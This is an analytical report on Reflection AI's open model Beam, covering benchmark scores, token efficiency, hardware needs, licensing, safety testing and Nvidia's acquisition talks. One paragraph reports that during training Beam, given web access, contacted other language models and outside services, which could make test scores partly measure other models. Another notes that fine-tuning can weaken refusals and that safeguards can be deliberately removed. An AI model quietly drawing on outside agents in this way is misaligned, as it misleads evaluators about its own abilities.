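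Using less computing per task does not reduce the number of chips needed by the same amount, though Deutscher describes Reflection's claim as needing a third to a quarter of the hardware. A server has to hold all 501 billion of Beam's parameters in memory, about two-thirds as many as GLM-5.2 has. A host with enough traffic to keep its chips busy could come close to the full saving, because each chip would finish more tasks per hour. A bank that runs Beam on its own server for a small team would save mainly on memory, and would pay for the chips even when they were idle.

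## How Beam scores against GLM-5.2 and other open models

Reflection claimed that Beam matched GLM-5.2 with much less computing, though its own figures put Beam behind Kimi K3. Independent measurements support the efficiency claim better than the claim that Beam matched GLM-5.2.

### Reflection's published scores

Two of Reflection's tests cover work that a customer might give a coding agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 asks a model to complete technical jobs on a command line, where it types instructions to a computer and reads the results. DeepSWE v1.1 asks it to carry out long software-engineering tasks. Reflection published these scores, in percent:

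| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

Beam and GLM-5.2 score about the same on both tests. Beam trails by 0.9 points on one and leads by 0.4 on the other, and a different tester could easily reverse either result. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 only 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Beam would have led by two points against that figure, so Reflection's comparison used the number less favourable to its own model.

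The scores also come from different testers. Reflection ran Beam's tests itself, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the company took its competitors' scores from Artificial Analysis and DataCurve. Differences in test setup can move a score by several points, as they seem to have done for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a gap of a point or two between Beam and GLM-5.2 doesn't show which model is better.

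The gaps between Beam and the two leaders are much too large to explain that way. On Terminal-Bench, Beam failed about one task in five, while V4.1 Flash failed fewer than one in ten. On DeepSWE, Beam trailed Kimi K3 by 23.6 points and V4.1 Flash by 29.8. Meta's larger Muse Spark Open also trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench, according to Marshall.

Reflection cited both coding and advanced reasoning tests in claiming that Beam matches GLM-5.2. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, which collects harder questions from experts, and 21% on CritPt, which consists of research-level physics problems. Strong models score close together near the top of a test like GPQA Diamond, so a tie there is weak evidence that two models are equally capable, and a tie on CritPt would be stronger evidence.

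Pogorelec reports that during training, once Beam had web access, it began to look for other language models online and send them questions. It also called outside services to read documents, which makes sense for a model that handles only text. Customers may find this useful, but if Beam did it during a test, the score would partly measure the other models, and a count of Beam's tokens would leave out theirs. Nothing indicates that this happened in the tests Reflection published, but anyone who repeats them with web access should check the logs for it.

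### The choice of rivals

Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 about seven weeks before Beam appeared. The newer model scores much higher on DeepSWE, reaching 61% in Mistral's chart, which would put Beam about 17 points behind. Both GLM models have the same number of active parameters, so a customer who switches to GLM-5.3 gets the better scores without paying for more computing per token.

Comparing Beam with the older GLM-5.2 is still reasonable, because a company would make that comparison if it wanted to build a product on an open model without reading a custom licence like GLM-5.3's.

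Reflection's chart of scores against tokens is harder to defend because it omits Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though Reflection published their coding scores. This leaves the chart comparing Beam's efficiency only with models that don't clearly beat it at coding, or that posed less of a competitive threat to Reflection.

Leaving Kimi K3 out of the chart matters little, because K3 has more than four times as many active parameters as Beam and nobody would choose it to save computing. DeepSeek's absence matters much more. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam belongs with the "workhorse" or "flash" models, the fast, mid-sized ones that generate the most tokens on OpenRouter, and he named DeepSeek as an example of a lab that makes them. By his description, V4.1 Flash is one of Beam's closest competitors, and it beat Beam by a wide margin on both coding tests. Reflection may not have had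 comparable token counts for such a new model, but without them the chart cannot show whether Beam is more efficient than the competitor most likely to win its customers.

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so it uses more computation per token than Beam, as do GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Inkling is also larger than Beam, with 975 billion total parameters, according to Tunguz (2026).

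GLM-5.2 was a convenient choice for another reason, which is that it is unusually wordy. Artificial Analysis measured these figures in June, on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index:

| Model | Score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 |

GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 but wrote 65% more tokens per task. To use a quarter to a third of GLM-5.2's computing on these tasks, Beam would have to write about 18,000 to 25,000 tokens. MiniMax-M3 was already within that range in June, though it scored lower than GLM-5.2. Writing half as many tokens as GLM-5.2 would be a real saving for its current users, but would not by itself make Beam exceptional among open models.

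*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* claims the three- to fourfold saving only over open models from Western companies. This narrower version is easier to believe because it excludes DeepSeek and MiniMax.

### What Artificial Analysis found

Reflection gave Artificial Analysis access to Beam before releasing the weights, and the firm praised Beam's token efficiency on 5 October, the day of the announcement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) treats this as a result, but Artificial Analysis was still testing Beam and was describing what it expected to find. It was also comparing Beam only with models of similar ability, so Beam could deserve the praise and still be far behind Kimi K3.

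After Reflection AI released Beam's weights, FutureSearch reported that the model scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tenth among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis then introduced version 5 of the index, and Beam's score fell to about 17.7, according to a later FutureSearch forecast. Beam had not changed, but the new version uses harder tests, and other models' scores fell too.

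According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Its nine tests include software engineering in open-source repositories, physics problems, questions about professional documents and scientific work on a command line. A newer edition of Terminal-Bench replaces the one Reflection used. Some tests include images for models that accept them, which may put Beam at a disadvantage against Kimi but not against GLM-5.2, since Beam and GLM-5.2 both read only text.

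These figures come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late November:

| Model (developer) | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 46 | $3.68 | 35.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 31 | $1.18 | 24.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 30 | $0.26 | 49.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 28 | $0.58 | 36.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (Xiaomi) | 27 | $0.13 | 55.3 |
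| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 25 | $2.02 | 6.3 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 20 | $0.59 | 13.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | 19 | $1.29 | 14.1 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 18 | $0.28 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 12 | $2.19 | 4.2 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 6 | $0.18 | 4.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored more than 2.5 times as high as Beam, but it cost 13 times as much per task and took 20 times as long. At least four other open-weight models also scored higher than Beam. Three of them came from the American companies Meta and Thinking Machines, which released them after Reflection had announced Beam.

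Beam does well against the Western models Reflection chose for its chart. It beat Nemotron 3 Ultra by six points at about an eighth of the cost, and scored three times as high as Muse Glimmer. Reflection told Fortune that Beam advanced the Western open frontier, and the independent comparisons with these two models support that claim.

### Whether Beam matches GLM-5.2

Beam's score of 30 and the 51 that GLM-5.2 scored in June are probably not on the same scale, so the 21-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much worse Beam is. On June's scale, a score of 30 would put Beam 14 points behind MiniMax-M3, but on version 5 of the index it is only one point behind. Either Beam does unusually well on the new tests, or Artificial Analysis had already changed the index by the time it scored Beam.

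The firm has scored MiniMax-M3 on both versions, which allows an indirect comparison between Beam and GLM-5.2. MiniMax-M3 was seven points behind GLM-5.2 in June and one point ahead of Beam in November. If GLM-5.2 still leads MiniMax-M3 on the new tests, it also leads Beam.

GLM-5.2 has probably kept some of that lead. In June it was also ahead of MiniMax-M3 on GDPval-AA, with an Elo rating of 1,524 to MiniMax-M3's 1,418. GDPval-AA gives models real-world work tasks from many occupations, with access to the web and a command line, and a panel of other models judges the results. The difference in ratings means the judges would prefer GLM-5.2's work about 65% of the time. Knowledge work of this kind makes up a quarter of version 5.

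This evidence is indirect, and a one-point difference between Beam and MiniMax-M3 is too small to rank them. But it fits Reflection's own figures, which show a tie on two coding tests. Coding is only a quarter of the index, and Reflection concentrated Beam's reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, so Beam could easily match GLM-5.2 at fixing bugs but be weaker at writing a report or answering questions about a contract. A company that wants a coding agent can treat Beam and GLM-5.2 as roughly equal until its own tests show otherwise, but there is less reason to assume this for a general office assistant.

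### Whether Beam uses fewer tokens

The outside evidence on tokens is better, although most of it is inferred from time and cost. Artificial Analysis calculates minutes per task by dividing output tokens by the speed at which the model's hosts generate them. Beam's 1.8 minutes (108 seconds) would mean about 11,000 tokens per task at 100 tokens a second, or about 22,000 at 200. To write the 43,000 tokens per task that GLM-5.2 used in June, Beam would have to run at nearly 400 tokens a second. The tasks have changed since June, so the comparison isn't direct, but Beam probably writes far fewer tokens than GLM-5.2.

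Comparisons with other models that scored similarly also suggest that Beam writes fewer tokens. MiniMax-M3 took nearly eight times as long as Beam on the same tasks, and Beam's hosting would have to be very much faster to account for all of that difference. K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is an even closer match to Beam, since it has 23 billion active parameters and also scored 18. It took 3.6 minutes per task, so if hosts ran the two models at the same speed, Beam wrote half as many tokens.

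The leaderboard also includes the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models in Reflection's chart. It took 118 seconds to begin its answer, including reasoning time, while Beam took 6.3. Some of that difference comes from Qwen3.8-Max's size, but even if each of its tokens took four times as long as Beam's, in proportion to its active parameters, it would still have written more than four times as many before answering. Nemotron 3 Ultra began its answer in 4.2 seconds, so Beam's reasoning is not the shortest in the chart.

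By early December, only two OpenAI models on low-effort settings finished tasks faster than Beam, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. A programmer who waits for each answer would notice this speed more than any other result.

Cost is a less reliable guide to computing because it depends on what hosts charge. The leaderboard lists K2 Horizon's cost as zero, though running it takes computing. GLM-5.2's cost per task on the older index was about 46 cents in June, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 32 cents in July. Beam's 28 cents is only an eighth below the July figure. The saving on identical work is probably larger, since the newer tasks seem to cost more. The cost per task of Moonshot's best model rose from 94 cents in July to $3.68 in November, though part of that increase may be due to the change of model. Pogorelec notes that Reflection says its estimate of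 computing does not measure the cost of running Beam.

Xiaomi's models are the main problem for Reflection's sales pitch. MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored nine points higher than Beam at less than half the cost per task, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 12 points higher for two cents less. Both took most of an hour on tasks that Beam finished in under two minutes. A company that runs its agents overnight would get better work from Xiaomi for less money. Beam better suits people who are waiting for the result and buyers who will not use a Chinese model.

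## From Beam's weights on 16 October to December 2026

Reflection published Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, eleven days after it unveiled the model. Meta had released a larger American open model the day before, and the press was already reporting that Nvidia might buy Reflection.

### Meta's Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens. Unlike Beam, it can work with images. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a test in which the model operated a video-editing program and searched footage frame by frame for the best moments.

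Artificial Analysis's scores from late November partly support the claim in Meta's title. Muse Spark Open scored 25 points, well ahead of Beam and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but by then Thinking Machines had released the stronger Inkling 2 Small. Meta had also limited its claim to American models, avoiding a comparison with Mistral Large 4 and the Chinese models.

Meta had promised this release in August, when Fortune (2026) reported that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the plan as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot and asked Washington to support American open models. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, by the time the weights came out and intends to keep it proprietary. Meta is therefore following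 OpenAI and Google, which also keep their strongest models closed.

Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools to developers, points out that Muse Spark Open is also a separate version from the Muse Spark that Meta sells through its API and whose weights remain closed. The two may behave differently, so a business's tests of one may not apply to the other.

Several hosts offered the model on the first day. Marshall reports that four providers on OpenRouter charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Each price is 15 cents below Z.ai's list price for GLM-5.2, and the output price is less than a third of Kimi K3's.

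Despite the model's low price per token, Artificial Analysis put its cost at $2.02 per task in late November, seven times Beam's. Most of that cost probably came from input, since an agent may read the same files again at every step. At the October price, $2.02 would buy about 475,000 output tokens. To write that many in the 6.3 minutes it took per task, the model would have needed to produce more than 1,200 tokens a second, which is implausibly fast for its size. The default settings may also add to the cost. Hugging Face says in its launch post that the model reasons at its highest effort unless the developer chooses a lower one, and recommends lowering it for easy tasks.

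### What Reflection published with the weights

Reflection released a standard edition of Beam and several quantized ones, which store each parameter in fewer bits. The quantized editions use less memory, but their answers are usually a little worse.

Reflection also published software for adapting and hosting Beam. Deutscher lists training recipes, which are code templates for training Beam further on a customer's own material, and tools that measure how such training has changed the model's abilities and safeguards. For hosts, Reflection supplied ready-made settings for several serving engines, the programs that run a model and distribute users' requests among the chips, and code that saves time by combining several steps of the calculation into one. More recipes were due within days for self-distillation, in which Beam learns from its own output.

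This material matters more for Beam than it would for a model from a famous lab. Developers already had tools and experience with Qwen and DeepSeek, so a new model has to save them enough money to justify learning it. Ready-made settings reduce the work of getting started. Meta also released Muse Spark Open with support for seven serving engines and for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. It advertised code that made individual calculations up to 3.95 times as fast, but the gain for the whole model was only 3% on the AMD chip for which Meta gives a figure.

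### How much memory Beam needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Full releases commonly use 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and quantized editions use eight or four bits.

| Bits per parameter | Beam (501.3 billion) | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,003 GB | 1,632 GB |
| 8 | 501 GB | 816 GB |
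| 4 | 251 GB | 408 GB |

An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Storing Beam's weights would therefore take eight H200s at 16 bits per weight, four at eight bits and two at four bits.

These are minimums, because quantized versions often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The four-bit version of GLM-5.2, for example, takes 476 gigabytes, about a quarter more than the simple calculation gives. If the same were true of Beam, its four-bit version would need about 317 gigabytes and therefore a third H200.

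A server also needs memory for the text it is processing, about 18 gigabytes for each conversation that fills Beam's million-token context. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total. Loading the 16-bit weights leaves about 125 gigabytes, enough for six such conversations at once, while loading the eight-bit weights leaves 627 gigabytes, enough for 34. A busy host therefore has good reason to use a quantized edition even if it owns enough chips for the full one.

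Meta promoted Muse Spark Open as a model people could run at home on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It needs two because its weights at eight bits exceed one machine's memory, as the table shows, but they fit comfortably in the combined terabyte. Beam would fit on one Mac Studio with room to spare at four bits, but at eight bits it would leave only 11 gigabytes free, which is too little for even one full-length conversation.

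The Mac Studio reads 1.2 terabytes a second from memory, which limits how fast it can generate text because it has to read the active parameters again for every token. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters take up 11.7 gigabytes at four bits, so one machine could produce at most about 100 tokens a second. Muse Spark Open at eight bits requires reading 42 gigabytes per token, so two machines could produce at most 57 tokens a second if they split the reading perfectly, or 29 if they took turns. Actual speeds would be lower, because these limits leave out attention and communication between the machines. A programmer could still work with either model at a third of its maximum speed. By comparison, GLM-5.2 managed only three to nine tokens a second on an earlier Mac Studio.

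A law firm or a small engineering company with confidential files could use a desktop machine instead of renting a server. The machine would suit only one or two users, so a bank with thousands of employees would still need a data centre.

### Safety testing before release

Since the White House framework exempted American open models, Meta and Reflection each decided for themselves when their models were safe enough to publish.

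Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public. It then tested the model for the most severe risks under its own framework and found that the model met the thresholds for release. The model card, published with the weights, contains detailed results, but Meta promised the full evaluation report for later. That order is awkward for an open model because outside experts who find a serious mistake in the report will be too late to stop the release.

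Reflection was still red-teaming Beam when it opened the waiting list on 5 October, so it had at most eleven more days to act on the results before publishing the weights.

Beam's training to refuse harmful requests may not survive customisation. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new material is harmless, because the new examples do not reinforce refusals. A hospital that trains Beam on medical records might not notice the change, though it could use Reflection's measuring tools to compare the model before and after training. Those tools do not stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards, and could help that person check that the removal had worked.

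Mistral was more cautious in one respect. Its outside testers had a less restricted version of Large 4, so they could see what the model might do for a user who had removed its refusals. That test is more informative when anyone can alter the weights.

### What the two licences allow

Beam's licence, Apache 2.0, lets a business of any size run the model, change it, build it into a commercial product and sell access to it, without paying Reflection, asking permission or publishing its changes. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also covers any patents Reflection holds on what it released, though a company loses that protection if it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent.

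Meta wrote its own Muse Model License for Muse Spark Open. It has two conditions that Apache 2.0 does not:

- Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- A company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model as a service.

The second condition depends on what a company sells as well as how much it earns. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue could use Muse Spark Open to sort its own invoices without a separate agreement, but a cloud company of the same size would need one to offer the model to its customers. A hosting startup with $5 million in revenue could offer the model without an agreement, but would have to negotiate one if it grew past the limit. Meta would then have the stronger position, because the startup's customers would already depend on the model.

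Products that combine the model with other software are harder to classify. If an accounting company with $50 million in revenue adds an assistant that runs on Muse Spark Open, its customers are paying for accounting software and, in a sense, for access to the model. The company would want a lawyer's opinion on this before launching the assistant, but it would not face the question if it used Beam.

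Meta's terms resemble the revenue limits that Moonshot and Alibaba set for their largest models. Meta is more generous with its small model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0 in August. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) therefore describes a return to openness with limits.

Such terms make it harder for a model to become a standard, because that depends on many companies investing in it independently. A host will hesitate to tune its servers for a model if the model's developer can refuse the host an agreement, and fewer hosts means less competition on price. Lawyers at large companies know Apache 2.0 and can approve it quickly, but they have to study each custom licence separately. Anyone who adapts the model also usually passes its conditions on to everyone who uses the adapted version.

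A custom licence, with a branding rule in later versions, did not stop Meta's earlier Llama models from being the most downloaded family on Hugging Face until September 2025. But Llama's main commercial limit applied only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which excluded a handful of Meta's largest competitors. A limit of $20 million in revenue affects most established hosting companies. Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and Nebius were still among the services that offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, and the larger ones have presumably reached agreements with Meta.

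Beam's licence therefore gives it an advantage over Muse Spark Open and the newest large Chinese models, but little or none over DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2, which have the MIT licence. A company that objects to custom terms but not to Chinese models had good options before Beam.

### Beam's price and first users

When the weights came out, Reflection's own hosted service was in a free public beta, and the company had not set a price for it. Partners such as the hosting company Baseten could set their own prices. In late November, Artificial Analysis put Beam's cost at 28 cents per task. Its leaderboard lists another model's cost as zero, so at least one host seems to have been charging for Beam by then.

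The delay was a disadvantage because Reflection was selling Beam on its cost per task, which customers could not calculate without a price. Meta had given a price but no token count, so customers could not calculate the cost per task for its model either.

Buyers are also paying more attention to cost per million tokens, the measure on which Beam looks worst. In VentureBeat's monthly survey on AI infrastructure, the share of respondents who named it as a factor in their choice rose from 11% in August to 23% in September, Marshall reports. Customers who compare models on that price will not see that Beam finishes a task in fewer tokens, so Reflection has to persuade them to run a trial on their own work first.

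There is little public evidence of who uses Beam. Its licence lets a company download the weights once, copy them to a hundred servers and never contact Reflection again, so use is hard to trace. That company's use wouldn't appear in OpenRouter's traffic data either. Reflection can observe paid work more easily. According to FutureSearch, it has an agreement to sell through Dell's AI Factory, a package of servers and software for companies that want to run AI on their own premises, as well as unpriced agreements with governments and Shinsegae. FutureSearch expects Reflection's revenue to follow a path similar to Mistral's, but starting later. It estimates that Mistral's revenue reached about $312 million a year after two and a half years.

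Chinese models still held the top five places on OpenRouter in early August 2026, so all the Western models started from a low base. Beam is aimed at the "workhorse" part of that market. Muse Spark Open is larger and costs more per task, so it seems less likely than Beam to displace cheap models from routine work.

### Nvidia's talks with Reflection

On 10 October, between Beam's unveiling and its release, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy the company. The talks were at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026).

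One possibility was an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on Reflection's staff and technology without buying the company. Constantin notes that this could avoid a lengthy review by competition authorities, which examine large mergers before they go ahead. Nvidia would be an obvious target for such a review because it supplies chips to nearly every Western AI lab.

Seven weeks later the outcome of the talks was still unclear. Mark (2026) called them early-stage on 30 November in *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, but that article relies on Financial Times and Bloomberg reports and may only repeat what was true in October. FutureSearch cites headlines that describe the talks as advanced. Neither source is strong evidence of how close the companies are to a deal.

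Buying Reflection at its latest valuation would cost Nvidia about $120 million per employee. Reflection's last funding round valued it at $27.5 billion including the new money, and FutureSearch estimates that it has about 230 employees. An acqui-hire might cost less, but Reflection's investors would have to agree to it, and some of them invested at that valuation only this year.

Nvidia already develops its own open models, but Beam scored higher than its Nemotron 3 Ultra and cost less per task. Nvidia could therefore gain a team that, at least by those measures, had got more out of Nvidia's chips than its own model developers had. It would also secure a large user of those chips. Reflection would no longer have to raise money every year to pay for computing.

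Customers could keep using Beam if Reflection were sold, because Apache 2.0 has no clause that lets a new owner withdraw permission for weights already published. But they could lose the independent company that promised to support and improve the model. FutureSearch thinks Nvidia might release later models under its own name. Nvidia would have less reason than Reflection to make them run well on AMD's or Google's chips, which would matter to customers who chose an open model to avoid depending on one supplier.

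Reflection is working towards a larger model. The Information reported that the company planned a first model in 2026 and a bigger one in early 2027. FutureSearch gives Reflection only an 8% chance of leading Artificial Analysis's ranking of open models at any time before 2028, down from 11% in its earlier forecast, because of how far Reflection is behind and how well funded its competitors are.

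### New models and new rules

When Beam first appeared in Artificial Analysis's ranking, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model, 16 points ahead of Beam. By late November, Moonshot had released the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro as the top open model. Few buyers could run Kimi themselves, because even at four bits per parameter its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than Beam's do at 16 bits.

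DeepSeek has also raised about $16 billion and said it will not turn to closed models, according to FutureSearch. That weakens the contrast between its funding and Reflection's. DeepSeek's new capital is several times the total Reflection has raised.

The Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek in October, according to a headline that FutureSearch cites. A department's ban applies mainly to its own staff and systems. Even if the government extended it to other agencies, private companies could keep using DeepSeek's weights. The ban would help Reflection most with federal customers, who were already its most likely buyers and were unlikely to choose a Chinese model anyway.

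A Chinese rule could have a much larger effect. FutureSearch reports that China has drafted an export-control list that would cover the weights of its most advanced models. Weights published on Hugging Face are available in every country, so a lab could hardly publish them there and comply with a strict export control. If China adopted and enforced the list, companies abroad could still use the best new Chinese models through an API, but could not run them on their own servers. They would keep the weights they already had, including Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but would have to look elsewhere for newer ones.
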